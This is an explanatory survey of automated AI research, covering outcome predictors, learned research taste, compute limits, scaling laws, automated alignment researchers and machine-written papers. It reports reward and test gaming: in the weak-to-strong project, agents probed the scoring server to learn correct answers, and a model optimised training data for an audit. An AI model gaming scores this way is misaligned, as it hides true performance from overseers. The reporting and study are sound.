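If testing every idea takes too much time or compute, a second model could predict the results. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) proposed training such models on past experiments and using their predictions as rewards. Each prediction would be only a proxy for the experimental result, but it would take seconds to produce.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a system to predict which of two competing research ideas would win on more benchmarks. They took pairs of ideas from conference papers, removed the results from the descriptions, and labelled the winner. They then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They tested the system on 1,585 later pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff.

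The system got 77 percent of the test pairs right. It saw each pair twice, with the order of the ideas swapped, and had to choose the correct idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25 percent, and one that guessed once and chose the same idea again would score 50 percent. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 percent with the search tool but without the training.

Papers usually report that their own method wins, so a model might do well just by choosing the newer idea. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found similar accuracy on pairs where the older idea had won. Adding the name of a famous laboratory to the losing idea did not make the system more likely to choose it.

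The paper also compared the system with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers with relevant experience judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each, and their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time. The system was right 64.4 percent of the time, a difference of seven pairs. Choosing the best researcher on each topic after the fact would have raised the human score to 60 percent. The result is good evidence that people find the task hard, but weaker evidence that the system is much better at it.

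The most demanding test used unpublished ideas, half of them written by language models. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours implementing each idea. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing baseline, and the system was right on 21 of 33 pairs, or 63.6 percent. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Always choosing the baseline would also have scored well if most of the new ideas failed.

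In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a much smaller model on pairs from public leaderboards for language tasks. They tested it on similar leaderboards, on leaderboards from other fields such as speech synthesis, and on pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected. A pair again counted as correct only if the model answered correctly in both orders.

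| Model | Language leaderboards (%) | Other fields (%) | Pairs from Wen and colleagues (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained to give only the answer | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Small model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason first | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5, without special training | 61.1 | 46.0 | – |

The small model easily beat GPT-5 on the kind of leaderboard it had trained on, but its advantage almost disappeared in other fields. Much of what it learned was therefore probably specific to language tasks. The version trained by reinforcement learning transferred somewhat better to other fields, even though its reasoning got shorter during training and often became superficial. For example, it sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates.

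Neither group used its predictor to train a model that proposes ideas. That would be a harder test of the predictor, because training would reward the proposing model for any idea the predictor overrated. Image generators trained to score well on models of human preference learn to exploit those models' errors in the same way.

### Learning taste from citations and ratings

Research taste includes judging whether a benchmark is worth improving, as well as predicting results on it. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), Tong, Li and colleagues tried to teach a model research taste using citations. They made about 720,000 pairs from 2.1 million papers, matching papers from the same field and period where one had many more citations than the other. They trained the model to pick the more cited paper in each pair from the titles and abstracts.

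Training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 69.7 to 82.7 percent on 1,000 test pairs of papers. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent without this training, though its own training data may have included information about which of the papers became influential. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training pairs, the trained model's score rose from 71.7 to 83.1 percent.

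This is much easier than choosing a research question, because an abstract usually describes what the researchers found. The model was judging finished work, whereas a researcher uses taste to choose a question before running the experiment. Citations also partly reflect how fashionable a topic is, and an important idea in a small field may get few.

Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model, which reads a paper and proposes several follow-up ideas. The judge compares every pair of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. They report that the trained model's ideas had higher potential impact than those of models without the training. But new ideas have no citations yet, so this estimate is also a prediction.

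*TIGER*, by Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026), trains models to match the taste of individual researchers. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 machine-written ideas on a five-point scale. For each researcher, a reward model learned to predict the ratings, and a small language model was then trained to propose ideas with high predicted ratings. The reward also penalised seven faults, such as repeating existing work or proposing a study that nobody could carry out. Another model rewrote each idea in neutral language before it was scored, so that persuasive wording would not raise the reward.

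The two researchers compared the small model's ideas with those from GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025. One preferred the small model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the other in 17 of 30. These are small majorities in a small sample, and the researchers judged how much they liked the ideas, not whether they worked.

A language model's ratings were a poor substitute for the researchers' own. A reward model trained on one researcher's ratings ranked 80 percent of held-out pairs in the same order as that researcher, while one trained on ratings by Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the researcher's order on only 46 percent.

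### Training the agent on many problems

A model that trains on one research problem may learn only what works on that problem. DiscoGen, the task generator described earlier, offers a way to avoid this by adding a third loop. In the first two loops, an algorithm trains a network and an agent improves the algorithm. The third, outer loop uses the agent's scores on the hidden datasets to improve the agent, and can give the agent a different task each time.

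Goldie and colleagues have run this outer loop only to tune the agent's written instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the instructions 30 times based on the agent's scores, while the agent's own model, DeepSeek-V3.2, stayed the same. The number of different tasks used for tuning ranged from one to 30. On new tasks from the same fields, instructions developed on 30 tasks rated 102 Elo points above those developed on one, equivalent to winning about 64 percent of comparisons. In fields left out of the tuning, the lead was 41 points, equivalent to winning about 56 percent, and the margins of error overlapped.

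They call training the agent's weights an obvious next step, but say they changed only its instructions because of the cost. Such training would also begin with many failures. In their tests of three openly available models, the best produced a working algorithm in 66 percent of attempts, but in only 41 percent when it had to write every editable part of the code. None of the three was rated above the standard code.

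Easier tasks would give the agent more successes to learn from. When DeepSeek-V3.2 started from working code instead of empty files, its success rate on a set of quick tasks rose from 75 to 92 percent. But the algorithms it produced often stayed close to the starting code.

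## What it costs to test a design, and whether small tests predict large ones

The automated experiments described so far were affordable because they used small models. Autoresearch, for example, trains its model for five minutes. AI companies want designs for models thousands of times larger, and they can't afford to try many designs at that size.

### How many tests a laboratory can afford

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. If so, the entire research compute budget would have been enough to repeat only a third of that year's training.

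To run more tests, a laboratory has to make each one smaller. The same budget would cover about 330 runs at a thousandth of the size of the year's training, or about 330,000 at a millionth. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games. For the budget to cover that many training runs, each would have to be about 130 million times smaller than the year's training.

The ratio is uncertain, and Whitfill and Wu call it their coarsest data. But even if OpenAI's research share was ten times as large, it would have covered only about three full-size runs.

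Laboratories therefore test designs on small models, but the results may not hold at larger scales. The best learning rate for a small model may be wrong for a large one, and an idea can become more or less valuable as training compute increases. Some faults appear only when training uses very large batches of data or thousands of chips.

### More candidates or a better test

A simple model shows how much this loss matters. Suppose a laboratory has N candidate changes to a design, and their gains at full size are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. It tests each one on a small model and adopts the one with the best result. The correlation between the small result and the full-size gain is ρ, which is 0 if the small test is useless and 1 if it is perfect.

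A candidate whose small result is t standard deviations above average has an expected full-size gain of ρσt. The best of the N results will on average be m(N) standard deviations above the mean, where m(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. So for the candidate that the laboratory adopts,

expected full-size gain = ρ × σ × m(N).

The table applies the formula to a weak test and a better one.

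| Correlation ρ | Candidates N | m(N) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 2.51 | 1.0σ |
| 0.4 | 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.5σ |
| 0.8 | 100 | 2.51 | 2.0σ |
| 0.8 | 10 | 1.54 | 1.2σ |

Testing a hundred times as many candidates raises the gain by about half, while doubling the correlation doubles the gain. The laboratory would need about two million candidates to reach a gain of 2.0σ with the weak test.

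A better test usually costs more. If it costs 100 times as much, the money needed to test 10,000 candidates with the weak test covers 100 with the better one, and the better test is still the right choice. At 1,000 times the cost, the same money covers only ten candidates, and the weak test is preferable. Language models can produce ideas very cheaply, but having more candidates adds little by itself. The models would help more by proposing better ideas or designing more predictive tests.

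The formula assumes that small results and full-size gains are jointly normal, that the candidates are independent, and that the average candidate neither helps nor harms. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. Agents often propose many versions of the same idea, so the effective number of candidates is smaller than N. The average candidate may also be harmful. If it is one σ worse than the existing design, the candidate that scores best out of 100 on the weak test only matches the existing design.

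The formula also treats ρ as fixed. A search that learns to exploit the small test will produce candidates whose scores predict their full-size value less well, as happened when the tasks in the search for Lion were too small. The formula also assumes a bell curve, which gives almost no chance of an idea far better than the rest, and such ideas may matter most.

### Extrapolating with scaling laws

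Designers can get more from small tests by running each candidate at several sizes and extrapolating the trend. They rely on scaling laws, which are formulas for how the loss falls as computing increases. A common form is

loss = E + A / Cᵇ,

where C is the computing used for training and E is the loss that no amount of computing can remove. Designers fit A, E and b to the results of small runs.

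Suppose two designs have the same E, and C is 1 for the smallest test. Design 1 has A = 2.0 and b = 0.09, and design 2 has A = 2.1 and b = 0.10. Design 1 has the lower loss in the smallest test, but the two are equal at about 130 times as much computing. When design 2 uses a million times as much computing as the smallest test, design 1 needs 2.7 times as much as design 2 to reach the same loss. A laboratory that tests at only one small size would therefore discard the design that is better at large sizes.

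Fitting b at several sizes could prevent this mistake, but the two values differ by only 0.01. Published estimates of b for language models range from about 0.09 to 0.15, partly because teams used different data and different ways of splitting text into tokens, the pieces that a model reads and writes. A comparison between designs therefore has to use the same data and the same splitting method for each.

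AI developers have already relied on a scaling law that turned out to be wrong. Under Kaplan scaling, a widely used law from 2020, most of any extra computing should go to larger models and relatively little to more data. In 2022 the Chinchilla paper found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Later work traced the earlier error to the use of small models, to leaving some parameters out of the count, and to a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. The two rules give similar efficiency at the model sizes used to fit the first one, but the loss in efficiency from following the wrong rule grows with scale.

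### Which improvements depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) studied how common such effects have been. By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this reduction by removing improvements from a small transformer and measuring how much more computing it then needed.

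Most of the changes tested saved less than a factor of two each. Multiplying these separate savings predicted a total saving of 21.7 times over an LSTM, the older kind of language network, but the changes together saved only 7.9 times. As with the parts of AlphaFold 2, testing the changes one at a time gave a misleading total.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A modern transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. The researchers estimated that the advantage would be about 77-fold at the amount of computing developers used in 2017, when the transformer appeared.

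Their results, extrapolated to the amount of compute used in 2023, give a total saving of a factor of 3,360. Moving from LSTMs to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and switching from Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling contributed a factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the saving on a logarithmic scale.

The last step extrapolates very far, so a small error in b would change the result considerably. Researchers have also put much less work into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers. Gundlach and colleagues report that the two changes still account for most of the saving even if the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents is 25 percent larger or smaller. They ran no experiments on training data, and their total is lower than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. But they directly measured how the transformer's advantage grew across the range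 of sizes they trained.

When Gundlach and colleagues removed all the post-2017 improvements together, the effect on efficiency was nearly the same at every model size, so small tests would have been a good guide to these changes. Small tests would also have shown the transformer to be better, but would have greatly understated its benefit to large models. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some ideas make small models worse and large ones better. A search that keeps only what helps small models would discard such ideas.

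### Muon, from a speed contest to large models

The optimiser Muon is a recent example of an idea that people found on a small model and then used on much larger ones. It came out of the Modded NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time. The same contest supplied the human result in the language task of Si and colleagues. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the optimiser improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35.

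Muon treats all the weights in a layer as one matrix, whereas Lion and Adam treat each weight separately. An update based on a running average of past gradients usually changes such a matrix strongly in a few directions and weakly in the others. Muon makes the changes equal in strength, so strengths of 10, 1 and 0.1 would all become 1. Lion does something similar to individual weights when it reduces each weight's update to +1 or −1.

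*MuonAll* (2025) describes how the Chinese company Moonshot AI adapted Muon by adding weight decay, which gradually shrinks the weights, and adjusting the size of the updates. Moonshot then used Muon to train a model with 16 billion parameters on 5.7 trillion tokens. That model is about 130 times the size of the 124-million-parameter one in the contest. The blogger varunneal reports that two larger Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, were also trained with Muon.

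Careful comparisons at small scale gave a less favourable forecast for Muon. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned eleven optimisers separately and compared them on models of four sizes. The fastest, including Muon, were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Someone extending this trend might have expected Muon to be no faster than AdamW on a large model.

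Weak baselines had inflated many of the speedups claimed for new optimisers. Changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as several new methods had claimed. Two optimisers could also swap rank late in training, as the learning rate fell, so researchers who stopped tests early to save money could pick the wrong one.

The size of the training batch matters too. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because the paper's most thoroughly tuned experiments used much smaller batches, which favour methods that average out noise.

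In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) then tested much larger models at the chip company NVIDIA. The largest had 72 billion parameters, of which it used about 8 billion for each token. Muon and a related optimiser, SOAP, consistently beat AdamW. They also kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, whereas AdamW got worse. Large batches let a company spread training over more chips, so this is a practical advantage that a contest on a small model could not have measured.

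The large runs also revealed problems. SOAP's loss jumped at large batch sizes until the NVIDIA team changed how SOAP updates its internal statistics. According to *Dion* (2025), an earlier estimate that Muon would add only 0.5 percent to the computing for a 405-billion-parameter model assumes that no chip repeats another's calculations. The existing software does repeat some of them, so Muon adds more than that. The NVIDIA team wrote new software to divide the work by layer.

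Muon's history therefore supports testing on small models, although people had to adapt the method at each larger scale. Muon also compares well with Lion, which came from an automated search. In the tests by Wen and colleagues, optimisers that handle each weight separately, including Lion, were on average less than 1.2 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW. Those that work on whole matrices, including Muon, were about 1.3 times as fast on models of up to about half a billion parameters.

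### Can research labour replace experiments?

If AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers while the number of chips stayed the same, progress might speed up enormously, or the AI systems might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. A writer at the research organisation Epoch AI says the question is how much experiment compute matters, not just whether it will be a bottleneck.

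Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written here as s, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If s is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed amount of computing. If s is below 1, a fixed amount of computing limits the speed of progress, however much labour is added.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson examines an earlier argument from Epoch AI that borrowed an estimate of s from American manufacturing, about 0.7. He uses the formula

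speed = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s.

K is research compute and L is research labour, and both equal 1 today. If r is negative and L grows without limit while K stays at 1, Lʳ shrinks to zero and the speed approaches 2^(−1/r). With r at −0.4, close to the manufacturing estimate, research could never go more than about 6 times as fast as today. The limit is 32 times with r at −0.2 and 1,024 times with r at −0.1.

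The limit also depends on the assumption that both weights are ½. With r at −0.4, giving compute a weight of ¼ raises the limit from about 6 to 32, and giving it ¾ lowers the limit to about 2.

Davidson thinks the manufacturing figure is weak evidence about AI research. Economists usually estimate s from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas automated research might change it by many orders of magnitude. Their data cover increases in the number of workers, but not in how fast workers think or how good their ideas are. Research can also adapt to a shortage of chips in ways that a factory can't, for example by running smaller experiments or stopping bad ones early.

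He puts r between −0.2 and 0, partly because talking with AI researchers left him finding the lower speed limits implausible. That judgement concerns the quantity in dispute, so it can't settle the question. Even so, he gives only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

A few months later, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure s from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If labour and compute are good substitutes, a company should respond by using much more compute per researcher. Their first estimate of s was 2.58, which means compute per researcher rises about sixfold when pay doubles relative to the price of compute.

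Their other estimate replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

experiments = x × research compute / training compute.

Here x is the factor by which the company can scale experiments down. If runs a thousand times smaller accurately predict full-size results, x is 1,000. This version gave an s of −0.10. In the model s cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If s were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

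The estimates differ because compute got cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Whitfill and Wu calculate that when s is below 1, research could accelerate explosively without more chips only if each improvement in algorithms made further proportional improvements easier to find, which they consider fairly implausible.

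Neither estimate is strong, because both rest on 27 yearly observations from four companies, with some of the pay data filled in from job postings. The second is also weakened by the assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, which Whitfill and Wu made because they had no separate figures for it. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, apart from x. It also puts training compute on both sides of the fitted equation, which helps explain why the fit looks so close.

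The two sides also disagree about whether better algorithms allow more experiments. Davidson argues that they do, because a more efficient algorithm lets a laboratory run more tests on models of a given ability. Whitfill and Wu reply in effect that the largest models benefit equally, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson had anticipated this objection, pointing out that the number of such experiments fell sharply over the previous decade, yet algorithmic progress did not slow.

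The results of Gundlach and colleagues weaken that last point. If much of the measured progress came from using the transformer with ever more computing power, the measured rate could stay high even while researchers found fewer new ideas. But Davidson's more basic reply is that researchers may not need near-frontier experiments, which depends on how well small tests predict large ones. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed x makes no difference to their conclusion, but if AI systems became better than people at extrapolating from small runs, x would rise and the same chips would supply more useful experiments.

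Newer economic models leave the question open. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats experiment compute as one possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, the compute that runs AI researchers and the compute that trains new models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that limited experiment compute could hold back progress but leaves this constraint out of its model.

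### When checking costs more than the work

Checking can use more tokens than anything else, even when no model needs training. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measured this for agents that keep the same language model but improve their own instructions, skills or code as they work through a series of tasks. The "tax" is the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself rather than to do the tasks.

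They tested six methods with two language models, on 105 software tasks and 89 tasks in a computer terminal. Three of the methods test proposed changes by rerunning the agent on tasks it has already completed, and these reruns made up between 74.8 and 93.6 percent of the tax for those methods. In one case, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to re-test older versions of itself and 182 million to do the 89 terminal tasks.

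Another method skipped these checks. After every four tasks, the agent used its recent failures to revise a short note to itself, which it read before later tasks. This method matched or beat the accuracy of the three token-heavy methods in every setting and used 66 to 71 percent fewer tokens in total, on average.

The saving in tokens is large, but the differences in accuracy are small. In one setting the note-taking agent solved 70 of the 89 tasks, and the best of the methods that used more tokens solved 69. Zhang and colleagues say that repeated runs and other task orders are needed to see whether the comparisons hold. The series were also short. The software agents started afresh after every 15 tasks, so an improvement that took many tokens to make had few later tasks in which to make up for them.

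The note-taking agent was also given the official result of each task, so its most important check, whether it had failed, took no extra work. But a laboratory that changes the design of a large model has to train the model to find out whether the change worked.

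## Research questions that have no score

Before every experiment described so far, someone had chosen the question and the measurement. A laboratory that compares optimisers has already decided that optimisers are worth comparing and that a lower loss is better. Researchers also have to choose the question, decide what evidence would answer it, drop failing approaches, and judge whether a result matters.

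Suppose an agent is searching a network for an internal signal that warns of the network's mistakes. It tests four signals and none works. There may be no such signal, the tests may have been too small, or the agent may have picked the wrong four. It could run bigger tests, try a fifth signal or give up, but it has no score for ranking these options.

### Alignment research with a score

People can sometimes turn an open question into a scored task. Anthropic did this in April 2026 for a problem in alignment, which is the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. In weak-to-strong supervision, the aim is to train a strong model well when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the performance gap recovered:

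PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 80 percent, and the student reaches 75 percent, the PGR is 0.75.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on the problem in parallel and shared findings and code. The models being trained had to predict which of two chatbot replies was better. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

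The comparison favours the agents in some ways. The people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server, so the test set worked as a validation set. Some agents also cheated. They could learn a correct answer by changing one prediction and seeing whether the score rose. None of the researchers had predicted the tricks the agents found.

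Tests on other data are more informative. The agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human baseline for code. Another leading method improved results on mathematics but worsened them on code. Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, where the gain was within the noise.

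Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), acknowledges that the company deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. People also gave each agent a different, vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although their PGR was still almost three times the human baseline.

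*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it in a small model. Testing a method took about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

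Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on only some of the benchmarks. A method that closes 40 percent of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4, while one that closes 90 percent on two and nothing on the third scores 0.

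The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea once and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. A more revealing experiment compared 30 runs that began from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. When a test takes half an hour, a poor first idea wastes little time, so good judgement at the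 start matters less.

In an early trial closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model. Sonnet 5 had optimised for that audit, so the 65 percent score is probably inflated.

In both projects, people had chosen the problem and built the tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research also includes tasks that are hard to supervise. On these tasks, agents could produce work that looks convincing but contains errors that neither they nor people notice. If nobody has thought to test for a failure, the agents have no score to optimise.

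### A machine-written paper passes peer review

Where research has no automatic score, expert opinion is the usual substitute. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities, produces whole papers for reviewers to judge. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe its four phases:

1. A language model proposes research ideas and discards those too close to published work.
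2. It writes and runs the experiments. In the more open-ended version, it builds a tree of programs, repairs the ones that crash and develops the most promising.
3. It writes the paper, makes the figures and looks up references.
4. An automated reviewer scores the result.

In 2025, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-written, but not which ones. One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as agreed beforehand.

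The workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, while the main conference accepted 32 percent. Three workshop submissions of average quality would have had about a 97 percent chance of at least one acceptance, and two acceptances would have been typical. One acceptance out of three is therefore a modest result, and the team's own researchers thought none of the papers was good enough for the main conference.

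People also supplied some of the judgement. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) report in *The AI Scientist-v2* that the system generated about forty ideas, from which the team picked three. They ran the whole process several times on each of these and submitted the best paper for each idea. Lu and colleagues point out, correctly, that the same papers would have appeared without this selection, only among many others and at greater cost. But picking out the good ones is a large part of research taste.

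The accepted paper tested whether a network generalises better if training penalises large changes in its internal representation from one step to the next. The penalty did not help, which suited a workshop on negative results. Yamada and colleagues checked the code and found that about 57 percent of the test data might also have been in the training data. The machine-written paper satisfied the workshop's reviewers, but they missed a flaw that could make its results unreliable.

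### Shadow evaluations

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for a stricter test than peer review. They point out that when the NeurIPS conference had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer can also submit many machine-written papers and report only the acceptances.

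Their alternative is the shadow evaluation, in which an agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors review the agent's work. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about "personas", the stable patterns in how a language model behaves. The agent had to find out whether changes to a model's weights could separate, measure and control these personas. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data without being retrained for each table. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that used the model's internal workings and went off only when accuracy fell.

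Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for its own language-model use, further credits for GPUs, and access to the web. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six, fixed a software fault during the runs, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers to be easier to read. They offered no help specific to either question.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken GPU set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck on errors. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make their papers look better.

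The original authors still rejected both papers clearly.

| Criterion | Personas | Alarm for table models |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

In the personas paper, the agent picked five traits, such as "formal" and "cheerful", without a principled reason. It trained models on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. The reviewer thought this might be circular, because the training text would teach the model to use those words. In the other paper, the agent tried a few internal signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no internal signal could do better than existing methods. The reviewer called this "proof by example".

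According to the logs, the personas agent had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches, rejected them all within fourteen hours using small or artificial datasets, and then committed to a paper about negative results. Each agent finished with more than half of its language-model budget unspent.

Each agent could also send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a different approach, although both had the time and tools to do so.

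Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving, but some of their coauthors blame faulty reasoning or an inability to abandon an early conclusion. The task may also have contributed, since it required a paper and gave the agents no option to report that they had found no answer.

To check whether the model or its software had caused the poor results, the researchers repeated the alarm question, but not the personas question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found and used a dataset with real shifts, whereas the earlier runs had relied almost entirely on artificial ones. It mismanaged its budget in a different way, spending the full $3,000 in just over two days, most of it on trying out hypotheses before any large experiment. It again produced underpowered experiments and no new contribution.

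With only two questions, agents that could produce an acceptable paper half the time would still fail both one time in four. The reviewers knew that a machine had written the papers, had their own preferred answers, and were coauthors of the evaluation. Some of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the results do not show how far the agents fell short of a person working under the same conditions. The evaluation gives stronger evidence of how the agents fail than of how often, because the same faults appeared in different runs and the reviews give specific reasons.

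### The view that research is more than a skill

Some critics doubt that better agents would be enough. In *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), François Chollet argues that a mind works well only in the environment it is adapted to, and that most human ability comes from language, tools and knowledge that other people created. If so, making one researcher cleverer, whether human or machine, removes only one of the limits on research.

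Chollet also treats science as a system that already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods for making further discoveries. But he judges that its progress has been roughly steady even as the number of researchers has grown exponentially. His explanation is that problems get harder, training takes longer, and larger fields are more difficult to coordinate. He expects AI research to face similar difficulties. The weak point in his argument is the claim of steady progress, because there is no agreed unit for measuring scientific progress.

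Experiments by Chen and colleagues support part of Chollet's argument. When they removed the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of the gap closed on one failure dropped from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. In a separate comparison, removing the initial literature survey lowered it from 29.4 to 20.7 percent. These are single runs, but they suggest that even automated research depends on shared knowledge. They also suggest a reply to Chollet, since a message board and a reading list are easy to provide.

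Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who also worked on the shadow evaluations, take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect people to keep automating AI development gradually, without a sudden moment when AI begins to improve itself, though they do not rule out a self-improvement loop. They also warn against equating more research with more progress. AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected unfashionable ones, which for many years included neural networks.

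Agents also seem to crowd around popular approaches. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 98 percent of the methods for one failure were variations on a single published approach, and 95 percent of the methods for another came from one family. This did no obvious harm in that study, since agents that explored more widely did not score higher. But crowding did hold back the weak-to-strong agents when they had no assigned directions. It may be a serious problem only when the popular approach fails.

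### Can taste be learned, or replaced?

Optimists reply that AI may be able to learn research taste from outcomes. As described earlier, a trained model can often predict which of two ideas will do better in experiments, and Chen and colleagues propose using these predictions to choose which slow experiments to run. Kirgis and colleagues add that a reliable judge of research could enable rapid progress through reinforcement learning. Their AI reviewers agreed with the experts in rejecting both papers, but this doesn't show that the reviewers are reliable, because one that rejected every paper would also have agreed.

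In a larger test, on papers submitted to ICLR in 2025, the automated reviewer built for The AI Scientist had an average accuracy of 66 percent on accepted and rejected papers. Lu and colleagues compare this with the same figure for human reviewers in an earlier NeurIPS experiment. But the automated reviewer accepted about 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, so an agent trained to get its papers accepted by this reviewer could earn high rewards without doing good research.

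Another reply is that many cheap attempts can make up for weak taste. Anthropic suggests that agents could "brute force" their way to findings that a researcher with excellent taste would have reached directly. Wen and colleagues say it is debatable whether research needs taste or only a diverse set of attempts. An agent that succeeds in 2 percent of its attempts has about an 87 percent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. A researcher who succeeds 30 percent of the time needs six attempts for about the same chance.

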